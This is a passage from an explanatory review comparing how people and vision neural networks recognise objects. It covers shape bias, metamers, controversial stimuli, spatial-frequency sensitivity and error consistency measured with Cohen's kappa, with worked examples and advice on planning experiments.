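| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that ImageNet networks rely mainly on local shape, not on texture. But by their own measures, the 6×6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape information, while smoothing left about 52% of the texture. Comparing observers under the same change is therefore safer than comparing the effects of different changes. The ResNet-50 with basic training lost 20% of its accuracy when smoothing weakened the texture, while people lost only 2%, so this network still relied on texture more than people did.

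Another test changes the object in a picture but keeps the texture the same. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) generated pictures made of 16 square pieces that show one object, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different object, such as an elephant, in another. A network gets a point only if it recognises both. With nine possible objects, guessing would succeed about 1.2% of the time (1/9 × 1/9).

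Doshi and colleagues tested 86 networks, including two of similar design that each recognised about 75% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. On the anagrams, the one trained only with class labels scored 24%, while the one trained with text scored 78%. Training networks on images with altered textures raised their shape bias a lot but hardly improved their anagram scores. A network can therefore have a high shape bias without being good at using the arrangement of an object's parts. A low anagram score is harder to interpret, because the pictures look like paintings and the unfamiliar style may cause some of the failures.

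### Newer networks

Texture bias varies between neural networks, and training can change it. Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images whose sharpness, contrast and colour gradually increased, roughly as they do in a child's vision. In one version, its shape bias rose from 0.34 to 0.90. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports a shape bias of 0.99 for Imagen, an image generator, and 0.60 for one of the larger versions of OpenCLIP. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) also finds that generative models favour shape more than traditional convolutional networks do, but the results vary a lot between kinds of object.

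Conventionally trained networks still tend to favour texture in cue-conflict tests. They mostly did so in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), while networks also trained with language shifted towards shape. But the result depends on the images. Kim and colleagues built a new set that showed shape and texture in separate images, and people could recognise both more reliably. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the old images and 0.49 on the new ones, where 0.5 means no preference. All the OpenCLIP and DINOv2 networks they tested favoured shape on the new set.

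Large commercial models can recognise objects by shape alone. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes, which have no texture or internal detail. Thirty-four, including some closed models, were more accurate than people.

A model that can recognise a silhouette may still not go by shape when other information competes with it. Lu and colleagues used pictures in which the elements of a scene form a hidden shape. GPT-4o identified the shape in 15% of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21% and Llama 4 Scout in 12%, although they were prompted to look for it. A ResNet-50 with the developmental training identified it in 36%. Newer commercial models may do better, but the test shows why a model's ability to use shape and its tendency to do so need separate measurements.

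### Images on which two models disagree

To make cue-conflict images, researchers must already suspect that shape and texture matter. Golan and colleagues developed a way to find informative images without such a guess. They start with random noise and gradually change the pixels until two models confidently give different answers. They call the resulting images controversial stimuli.

For example, suppose model A should see a 7 and model B should see a 3. The procedure tries to increase the smallest of four numbers:

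min{P_A(7), 1 − P_A(3), P_B(3), 1 − P_B(7)}

Here P_A(7) is the probability that model A gives to the image containing a 7. If A gives 0.95 to 7 and 0.05 to 3, and B gives 0.90 to 3 and 0.20 to 7, the image scores 0.80. If both models see only a 7, the score is close to zero because P_B(3) is low. At least one of the models fails to predict how people classify a high-scoring image, whatever answer they give.

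In the first experiment, 30 people rated 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits, and the researchers compared these ratings with the outputs of nine models. The model that best predicted the ratings learns what images of each digit look like, instead of only learning to tell the digits apart. In a second experiment, which used small photographs of objects, a model that combined both kinds of learning did best. No model in either experiment predicted people's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

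In the second experiment, a version of VGG-16 ranked first of seven models at predicting people's ratings of ordinary photographs, but fourth when the controversial images were included.

The method can also separate networks that differ only in their training. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) compared six VGG-16 networks with people's judgements of how different two faces looked. Controversial pairs of faces singled out a best network, while random pairs and pairs chosen to cover a wide range of differences did not. That network had learned to infer the settings a computer program had used to generate each face.

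Many controversial images look meaningless to people. When Golan and colleagues paired two models that had only learned to tell classes apart, the images often contained no recognisable digit. Such images count against both models but don't show which is closer to people. The number of possible disagreements also grows quickly with the number of classes. Two models can disagree in 90 ways with ten classes and in 999,000 ways with 1,000 classes, so researchers would have to choose a sample.

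*Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) applies a similar idea to small changes in an image. It looks for distortions that some models are more sensitive to than others. Researchers can then discard the models whose sensitivity is far from people's and repeat the procedure with the rest.

### Metamers

Metamers are physically different inputs that a system treats as the same. For example, a mixture of red and green light can look exactly like pure yellow light to a person. Networks have metamers too. If a layer recorded only the average brightness of an image, any two images with the same average would be metamers for that layer.

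Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used metamers to find out which differences between images a network ignores. They recorded a layer's activations for a photograph, then adjusted random noise until it produced almost the same activations. All later layers also responded almost identically, so the network gave both images the same label. People then chose one of 16 classes for each new image.

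People could recognise many of the metamers made from early layers. Their accuracy fell for metamers made from later layers, and for the last layers it was close to the 6.25% expected from guessing. This happened with all ten vision networks. Many of the late-layer metamers looked like noise.

Mahner and colleagues predict a new image's scores on the dimensions from the activations in VGG-16's penultimate layer, so a metamer for that layer would have almost the same predicted score on every dimension as the original photograph. If VGG-16 resembles the networks that Feather and colleagues tested, an image that looks like noise could score as high on "animal" as a photograph of a dog. A dimension's name can therefore describe its scores for photographs very well and fail completely for other images.

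Metamers can mislead if the adjustment fails, so Feather and colleagues used only images whose activations closely matched the original's and that received the same label. A more basic limitation is that noise-like images show what a network ignores, but not which features it uses to classify photographs. Even if people recognised every metamer, they might still ignore differences that matter to the network.

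Some of what a network ignores is specific to that network. People were better at recognising metamers that other networks also recognised. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) matched the late-layer activations of several networks at once, which could produce natural-looking, recognisable images. According to *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), which summarises the later experiments by Feather and colleagues, the biggest improvement in recognisability came from adversarial training, which exposes a network to inputs with small changes designed to cause errors. But no modification made the metamers as easy to recognise as photographs.

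### Noise at different spatial frequencies

An image contains information at different scales, which researchers describe as spatial frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Researchers can test which scales an observer uses by adding noise at one scale at a time. If noise at one scale makes objects much harder to recognise, the observer probably depends on information at that scale.

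In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) tested 14 people and 76 networks on grey, low-contrast photographs with noise added at four strengths in each of seven frequency ranges. For each range, they estimated the noise strength at which each observer's accuracy fell to 50%. A curve through the seven results shows which frequencies the observer is sensitive to.

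People's curves were about one octave wide, so the highest frequency in the range was twice the lowest. Other researchers had found the same width when people recognised letters and simple striped patterns. The networks' curves were two to four times as wide, covering a fourfold to sixteenfold range of frequencies. Noise can therefore disrupt a network at frequencies that hardly matter to people.

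The width, centre and height of the curves together explained 51% of the variation in shape bias between networks. Adversarial training made networks more robust but widened their curves further. So a change that makes a network more human-like on one test, such as metamers, can make it less human-like on another.

Noise can disrupt recognition by covering up useful information, but it could also activate units that normally respond to something else, especially in networks trained on clean photographs. The test images were unusual even without noise. When Subramanian and colleagues skipped the usual rescaling of pixel values, only 20 of the 76 networks recognised more than half of the noise-free images. Researchers could check the result by removing each range of frequencies instead of adding noise to it.

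### Maps of important regions

Two observers can also give the same answer by using different parts of an image. Researchers can map the parts people use by hiding random regions in many copies of a photograph, recording which copies people recognise, and averaging the visible regions of those copies. The same procedure works for a network. If people rely on a bird's head and the network relies on the water behind it, their maps will differ even if both answer "waterbird".

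Researchers more often map the network alone. Lu and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, the heatmap method described earlier, to cue-conflict images. Their ResNet-50 with developmental training relied mostly on regions spread over the object's shape, while an ordinary ResNet-50 relied more on small patches or on the background. They describe the developmentally trained network's pattern as closer to human decision making. This is plausible, but they compared two networks with each other, and testing the claim directly would require maps from people looking at the same images.

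Even identical maps wouldn't prove that a person and a network use the same strategy. Like other heatmaps, these maps only show where the information is, so the person could be using the shape of a bird's wing while the network uses its colour.

### Different strategies or different conditions?

A network and a person may also give different answers because they receive different inputs, have learned from different examples or understand the task differently. These explanations have different consequences for claims about strategy.

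The most serious problem is that people and networks receive different input. The eye filters out some of the fine detail in an image, whereas a network receives every pixel. Wolff and colleagues raised OpenCLIP's shape bias just by blurring the images. Part of the difference between people and networks on the original images may therefore arise before either starts to recognise the object. To compare the later steps, researchers have to match the inputs first.

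A network that learned to use texture because texture predicted the right answers during training still uses texture. Its training explains where the strategy came from, but also limits what researchers can conclude about the network's design, since Lu and colleagues changed the shape bias of the same ResNet-50 by changing its training images. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) makes a similar point about language models. One model may predict people's judgements better than another because of its training data, design, training task or learning rule, and comparing finished models can't show which. To find out, researchers have to train networks that differ in only one of these respects.

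The instructions and the response format can also affect whether people answer by shape or texture. Someone who sees a cat shape with an elephant's skin may notice both but has to choose one. Silhouettes on the response buttons could make "cat" the more likely choice. Burgert and colleagues used written class names instead, and added a "not clear" button so that uncertain participants didn't have to guess. A good comparison would also tell people to go by shape in one condition and by texture in another. If their answers changed completely, the usual human shape bias would reflect a default rather than a limit on what people can do.

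### Sorting people and networks by strategy

In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave people and networks the same training, one example at a time. They asked 207 people to learn which cartoon insects were "good" and which were "bad". The insects differed in their wings, antennae and body pattern, with two versions of each, which makes eight possible insects. A rule based on one feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six of them, and the other two were exceptions.

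Someone who has learned only the rule and someone who has also learned the exceptions will give the same answers for the six regular insects and differ only on the exceptions. The researchers therefore classified strategies only in parts of the experiment that included exceptions.

The classifier compared each person's answers with nine fixed patterns, including the rule alone, the rule with exceptions, rules based on the wrong feature, and always giving the same answer. It chose the pattern that matched the most answers, allowing for occasional mistakes, unless random guessing explained the answers better. In a block of 48 trials, a pattern had to match at least 31 answers to be chosen over guessing.

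For each person, the researchers also trained a small network on exactly the same sequence of insects, and sorted the networks with the same classifier. The order of training had similar effects on both, as the final test shows:

| Exceptions during training | People who used the rule with exceptions | Networks that used the rule with exceptions | People who used only the rule | Networks that used only the rule |
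|---|---|---|---|---|
| became more common | 65.3% | 51.4% | 22.2% | 19.4% |
| equally common throughout | 44.4% | 41.3% | 30.2% | 39.7% |
| became less common | 19.4% | 29.2% | 56.9% | 58.3% |

Across all the classified parts of the experiment, the share of people using a strategy differed by an average of 9.1 percentage points from the share of networks with the same kind of training that used it. When the researchers randomly reassigned the networks to the three kinds of training, the average difference rose to 12.0 points.

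Some of this similarity is built in, because the researchers chose the networks' learning rate, internal noise and rate of random answers to reproduce people's average accuracy during learning. But in a second experiment, with 1,027 people, they refitted only the rate of random answers. Some participants first practised a task that depended on one feature, and others a task that depended on two. Introducing the exceptions gradually helped both people and networks more if they had practised with one feature than with two.

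The networks received the three features as numbers, so they didn't have to recognise wings or antennae in a picture. The study therefore compares how people and networks combine information, but not how they extract it from an image. The classifier describes patterns of answers, so two learners in the same group could have reached the same answers by different internal steps, for example by memorising all eight insects or by applying the rule and then checking for exceptions.

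People whom the classifier identified as knowing the exceptions took longer to respond to them than to regular insects, as one would expect if they had to override the rule. Rubruck and colleagues could examine the networks' representations directly, and found that in this simple task, networks that spread the eight insects over more dimensions in their hidden layer did better on the exceptions (a correlation of 0.70).

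## Comparing errors trial by trial

Rubruck and colleagues could sort learners by strategy because they had listed possible strategies in advance. Nobody has such a list for recognising photographs, but researchers can still compare a network with a person without first guessing the strategy either one uses. They show both the same images and record which ones each gets wrong. If the two recognise objects in the same way, they should tend to fail on the same images.

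### Error consistency

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced a measure for this called error consistency. It uses only whether each answer was right or wrong. Two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong, and the measure compares their rate of agreement to the rate expected by chance.

Suppose a person and a network each recognise 80 out of 100 images. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on about 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they will agree on 68%. Now suppose they actually agree on 76%:

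| | Expected by chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| both right | 64 | 68 |
| both wrong | 4 | 8 |
| only one right | 32 | 24 |

Cohen's kappa (κ) expresses the additional agreement as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25

A κ of 1 means the two observers get exactly the same images wrong, and a κ of 0 means they agree no more than chance predicts. The correction for chance matters most when accuracy is high, because two observers who are each 95% correct agree on at least 90% of the images even if they never miss the same one.

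Even with this correction, κ depends on accuracy. Suppose the network is 95% correct and the person 60%. They would agree on 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 59% of the images by chance. Out of 100 images, the network gets 35 more right than the person, so they must disagree on at least 35 and can agree on at most 65. The highest possible κ is therefore (0.65 − 0.59) / 0.41 ≈ 0.15, which they reach only if the person also misses every image that the network misses.

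The ceiling on κ depends on the accuracies themselves as well as the gap between them. With accuracies of 67.5% and 32.5%, which are also 35 points apart, κ could reach 0.38. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that κ is 0 whenever one observer makes no errors.

### Kappa as a copying probability

Klein and colleagues interpret κ as a probability of copying. Suppose the network copies the person's result, right or wrong, on some randomly chosen images and answers the others independently. If both have the same accuracy, κ equals the probability that the network copies. In the example above, where κ is 0.25, the network would copy on 25 images out of 100 and agree by chance on 68% of the other 75, or 51, giving 76 agreements in total.

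If the accuracies differ, κ is the copying probability multiplied by a correction factor. If p is the accuracy of the observer whose results are copied and q is the other observer's accuracy, the factor is

(1 − p² − (1 − p)²) / (1 − pq − (1 − p)(1 − q))

If a person is 60% correct and a network is 95% correct, the factor is 1.17 when the network copies the person and 0.23 when the person copies the network. A κ of 0.10 would then mean that 9% of the results were copied in the first case and 43% in the second. The factor is always 1 when p is 0.5, so if a network copies people who are right exactly half the time, κ equals the copying probability whatever the network's accuracy.

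Of course, the network doesn't copy anyone. The model describes how much two sets of results overlap, not how the overlap came about.

### The model-vs-human benchmark

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) built model-vs-human, a widely used benchmark for such comparisons. They tested 90 people and 52 networks on 17 sets of unusual images, including silhouettes, sketches, cue-conflict images, and photographs with added noise or low contrast. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then saw a noise pattern that limited further processing, and then chose one of 16 categories. The researchers converted each network's 1,000 class scores into the same 16 categories.

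They calculated κ for each pair of a network and a person, separately within each condition, such as one strength of noise, and then averaged over people, conditions and image sets. Some networks were at least as accurate as people on most of the image sets, but their errors still differed from people's. People's errors agreed much better with those of other people.

On five of the sets, including sketches and silhouettes, people were more accurate than the networks, and the more accurate networks also made more human-like errors. On the other twelve, where the networks were more accurate than people, the more accurate networks did not make more human-like errors. The ceiling on κ may explain part of this pattern, because it rises as a network's accuracy gets closer to people's. Improvement brings a network closer to people's accuracy if it started below them, but moves it further away if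 it was already above them.

Networks also agree with each other surprisingly well. In their 2020 study, Geirhos and colleagues examined CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections whose designers had modelled it on the primate visual system. On 1,280 cue-conflict images, its errors hardly resembled people's, but they closely matched those of an ordinary ResNet-50:

| Pair of observers | κ |
|---|---|
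| two people | 0.331 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

One possible reason is that networks trained on the same photographs learn the same shortcuts. In support of this, the 2021 study found that two copies of one network, each trained on a different image set, agreed less than two different networks trained on the same set.

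Another reason is the conversion from 1,000 classes to 16. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, reanalysed the benchmark's edge drawings and found that the conversion made networks favour certain categories. If two networks both answer "bird" too often, they will miss many of the same images, even if they process them differently. The researchers also found that κ was low for pairs of observers with very different accuracies, as expected from the ceiling.

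To avoid both problems, Qian and colleagues developed a measure that uses internal activity instead of answers. For each pair of categories, such as cars and chairs, they find the weighted sum of activations that best separates the two. This sum gives every image a score for how strongly the activity favours one category over the other, and they correlate the scores of two observers. They applied the method to recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques and to 43 networks trained on ImageNet. The correlation between the two monkeys was 0.57. The correlation between a network and a monkey averaged only 0.29, and it was lower for networks with higher ImageNet accuracy.

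Fitting ordinary classifiers to the same data gave κ values of 0.22 between the monkeys, 0.23 between networks, and 0.13 between networks and monkeys. Networks therefore no longer agreed with each other unusually well, but they still differed from the monkeys. The monkeys only looked at the images, though, so the "decisions" came from the researchers' classifiers. Like VGG-16's simulated odd-one-out choices, these decisions show what information is available in a representation rather than what the animal does with it.

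### How uncertain are the values?

Most published values of κ come without any measure of uncertainty. Klein and colleagues calculate one by bootstrapping. They draw 400 images at random from an experiment with 400 images, allowing repeats, and recalculate κ. They repeat this many times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

These ranges are wide. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images, roughly equal to the difference the benchmark found between people and networks. The interval is wider when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%, because there are few correct answers or few errors to compare. With few images, the estimates also tend to be too low, because in some random draws one observer makes no errors, which gives a κ of 0.

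Klein and colleagues then applied the method to the whole model-vs-human benchmark. They confirmed the main finding that people were clearly more consistent with each other than any network was with them. But every network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. The Brain-Score benchmark, which ranks networks by their similarity to the brain and to behaviour, uses the same human data. A version of CLIP came first on that benchmark, but any of the other networks in the top ten could have been second.

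Two networks whose intervals overlap may still differ in how human-like they are. Both classify the same images and are compared with the same people, so an unusually hard sample of images may lower κ for both. Bootstrapping the difference between their κ values would account for this and could reveal differences that are not clear from the separate intervals. The ranking was fairly stable. Its average rank correlation with the bootstrapped rankings (Kendall's τ) was 0.88, which means that about 94% of pairs of networks kept their order on average.

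### Planning an experiment

The advice of Klein and colleagues can be turned into a procedure:

1. Choose the difficulty using a pilot study with people. Klein and colleagues recommend an accuracy of about 75%, and never more than 90%. An accuracy of 50% would make κ equal to the copying probability, but people may lose motivation if they fail too often.
2. Decide how small a difference in κ the experiment has to detect, and simulate data to find out how many images this requires. As a rule of thumb, each observer should classify at least 1,000.
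3. Show every person and network exactly the same images, with the same answer options. Use a different random order for each person, so that tiredness doesn't produce errors on the same images.
4. Calculate κ between people as well as between people and networks, because a network's κ means little without this comparison.
5. Report both accuracies and the highest κ they allow alongside each value.
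6. Bootstrap every κ, and bootstrap the difference directly when comparing two networks. If the set contains several versions of one photograph, draw them together.

The copying model can generate the simulated data in the second step. Suppose the researchers expect people to be 75% correct, a network to be 85% correct, and κ to be 0.30. The correction factor is 0.375 / 0.325 ≈ 1.15, so the simulated network should copy 0.30 / 1.15 ≈ 26% of a person's results. To be 85% correct overall, it must be right on 88.5% of the remaining images. Generating many such datasets with the same number of images shows how much κ varies between them.

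### Blurring the images

In February 2026, Wolff and colleagues raised a network's error consistency with people without retraining it. The highest score on the model-vs-human benchmark had been 0.31, for the image generator Imagen used as a classifier. Wolff and colleagues suspected that Imagen made human-like errors because it shrinks its input to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. Some researchers had suggested instead that the cause was learning to generate images rather than only to tell classes apart.

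They tested this on a large OpenCLIP network that had learned to match images with text. They left its weights unchanged and either shrank the test images to 64 × 64 pixels and enlarged them again, or blurred them. The blur replaced each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, using a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels. In the table, accuracy is the average over all 17 image sets:

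| | Error consistency with people (κ) | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| people | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, original images | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, shrunken images | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |

Blurring narrowed the gap between OpenCLIP and people from 0.15 to 0.06. It also improved error consistency for almost all the other networks tested. As blur increased, κ peaked and then fell, while shape bias kept rising. A network's errors can therefore become less like people's even when its shape bias is very similar to theirs.

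Wolff and colleagues explain the result by comparing the blur with human contrast sensitivity, which describes how faint a striped pattern can be before people stop seeing it. At short viewing times, people are much less sensitive to fine stripes than to broad ones. They used a published formula to estimate people's sensitivity for images shown for 200 milliseconds, as in the benchmark. The blur that best matched this estimate had a standard deviation of about 2.5 pixels, the same as the blur that gave the highest κ.

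The match matters because the researchers chose the amount of blur by trying different values on the benchmark itself, which could make 0.37 too optimistic. The contrast sensitivity curve came from other experiments, and using it as the filter still gave a κ of 0.365. A filter they trained to maximise error consistency also removed mostly fine detail and reached 0.38, but they trained and tested it on the same images.

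Blurring also brought the network's accuracy down to the human level, which could raise κ by itself. The average accuracies of 72% and 78% hardly limit κ, since they allow values up to 0.84, but the accuracy gap may be much larger in individual conditions. A different distortion, such as hiding random patches, could test this if it lowered the network's accuracy by the same amount in each condition. If κ rose just as much, the loss of fine detail would not explain the rise.

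The blurring study also doesn't rule out an effect of learning to generate images. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* kept a network's design, size and training images the same and varied only how much training rewarded classifying images and how much it rewarded modelling what images look like. A mixture of the two gave the highest error consistency with people. Differences in resolution can't explain this result. However, even the best mixture scored below Imagen.

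### The same network with a different input

OpenCLIP turned pixels into answers the same way before and after the blurring. People who take off their glasses also make different mistakes, without having learned a new way to recognise objects. Error consistency therefore reflects every stage between the image and the answer, including the eye, so a low κ doesn't show at which stage two observers differ.

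In this case, part of the difference seems to come from fine detail that the network received and people could hardly see in 200 milliseconds. Using that detail is still part of the network's strategy, because a strategy includes which information a system uses. But we learn less from the difference about how people and the network combine the information that both have. The rise in shape bias from 0.60 to 0.96 also shows that OpenCLIP could already recognise objects by their shape, although texture often outweighed shape in the original images.

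The result also matters for interpretable dimensions, because researchers derived VGG-16's from sharp photographs. Blurring the photographs would change the activations and therefore the dimensions. If this made the visual bias much smaller, some of the bias would come from detail that people can't see or don't take in. The blur would have to match the conditions in which people made their odd-one-out choices, since people see finer detail when they can look for longer.

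### What shared errors can show

Geirhos and colleagues describe shared errors as necessary but not sufficient evidence of a shared strategy. Their example is Quicksort and Mergesort, two methods for sorting a list. They work differently but always produce the same output, so comparing their outputs could not tell them apart.

With photographs, a person and a network may share errors simply because some images are harder than others. Suppose both recognise every image in the easy half, but each is right on only 60% of the hard half, where their errors are unrelated. Both have an overall accuracy of 80%. They agree on all the easy images and on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the hard ones, or 76% overall, so κ is 0.25, as in the first example. The hard photographs might just be dark, which would make them harder for both.

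The benchmark calculates κ separately for each distortion strength, which removes some of this effect. But images with the same amount of noise can still differ in difficulty, for example because the object is smaller in one image than in another.

A low κ isn't conclusive either, even when accuracies match. If people press the wrong button or stop paying attention, their errors will be partly random, and two people who use the same strategy will have a κ below 1. Showing each person the same images twice would help estimate how much of their error is random. A network that makes the errors most people make can agree with individual people more than they agree with each other, because it doesn't share their lapses. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible κ on the benchmark is 0.674, well above the 0.43 between people.

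### Which wrong answer?

Error consistency ignores what the wrong answers are. If a person mistakes a bear in a dark photograph for a dog and a network labels it a truck, κ counts this as agreement because both are wrong. If both answers were "dog", that would be better evidence that they used similar information, since the darkness may explain why both failed but not why they gave the same wrong answer.

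*HumanDec* (Hou, November 2026) studied whether models can learn to predict people's specific mistakes. Hou used four models that take images and text as input, and trained one version of each on the answers people gave in the model-vs-human benchmark and another on the correct labels. Each training run left out one set of images (blurred photographs, noisy photographs or sketches) for testing. Hou also tested the models on ImageNet16H, a separate experiment in which 145 people classified 4,800 images.

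When a person in ImageNet16H made a mistake, the versions trained on human answers gave the same wrong answer 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points more often than those trained on correct labels. The improvement was small, but it held for all three training sets, and none of the 95% intervals included zero.

The versions trained on correct labels were still better at predicting people's answers overall. Across all combinations of model, training set and random starting point, they did better in 29 of 36 comparisons on ImageNet16H, and the other seven were inconclusive. But on the images left out of the original benchmark, the versions trained on human answers did better in 31 comparisons, and the other five were inconclusive.

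The two results for ImageNet16H are compatible because predicting a mistake has two parts:

P(dog) = P(wrong) × P(dog, if wrong)

If a model gives an image of a bear a 40% chance of being misidentified, and gives "dog" 75% of the wrong answers, it predicts "dog" with a probability of 0.30. Training on human answers can improve a model's estimate of which wrong answers people give while worsening its estimate of how often they are wrong. People were right about 78% of the time in ImageNet16H but only 63–65% of the time on the training images, so the models may have learned to overestimate how often people make mistakes. This can't be the whole explanation, because the versions trained on correct labels usually still did better after Hou readjusted the models' probabilities using some of the ImageNet16H answers.

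Two observers may give the same wrong answer simply because some categories look alike. Bears, for example, look more like dogs than like trucks, so observers will often confuse the same categories. To test this, Hou trained two of the models on the average answers for each category instead of the answers for each image. On the images left out of the benchmark, models trained on the answers for individual images predicted better in 17 of 18 comparisons, so people's mistakes depended on more than the category. On ImageNet16H, models trained on the category averages predicted better overall in all 18 comparisons.

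Another possible control is to compare images that people find equally hard, but Hou cautions that the share of people who get an image right is only a rough measure of its difficulty. If three out of four people recognise an image, it may be fairly hard for everyone, or it may be easy and one person was distracted. A model trained on human mistakes could also learn to imitate them without using the same information as people, so predicting those mistakes better doesn't show that it shares their strategy.

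### Predicting errors from dimensions

Error patterns show that two observers differ, but not what the difference is. Dimensions can help identify it. For example, researchers can test whether low scores on the animal-related dimension predict which animals VGG-16 and people miss.

Suppose a network and people each recognise 80% of a set of animal photographs, and half of the photographs score high on the dimension. The table shows two possible results, assuming that errors are unrelated within each half:

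| | Network, high / low scores | People, high / low scores | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the network's errors follow the dimension | 96% / 64% | 80% / 80% | 0 |
| both follow the dimension | 96% / 64% | 96% / 64% | 0.16 |

In the second case, the dimension accounts for all the shared errors, because κ would be 0 if the researchers calculated it separately for the high-scoring and low-scoring photographs. If κ stayed at 0.16 within each half, the shared errors would have another source.

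A real analysis would use the full range of scores. For each observer, the researchers could fit a model that predicts errors from the dimension and from the image's difficulty:

log-odds of an error = a + b × score + c × difficulty

For the network, researchers could measure an image's difficulty by the share of people who get it wrong. If b is clearly negative, low scores on the dimension predict network errors that difficulty for people doesn't explain. For people, this measure would also remove any effect the dimension has on them, so researchers could use the object's size, contrast and viewing angle instead.

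The predictions have to hold for images that the researchers didn't use to fit the model. With 1,000 images and an accuracy of 75%, there are only about 250 errors, and with 70 dimensions, some will seem to predict the errors by chance. Picking a few dimensions in advance would be safer, for example those whose scores differ most from the scores of their human counterparts.

Dimensions can also predict which wrong answer an observer will give. For example, if VGG-16's labels depend on the animal-related dimension, the network should mistake cages for animals more often than for vehicles or furniture. Removing the dimension should then prevent these mistakes but not others.
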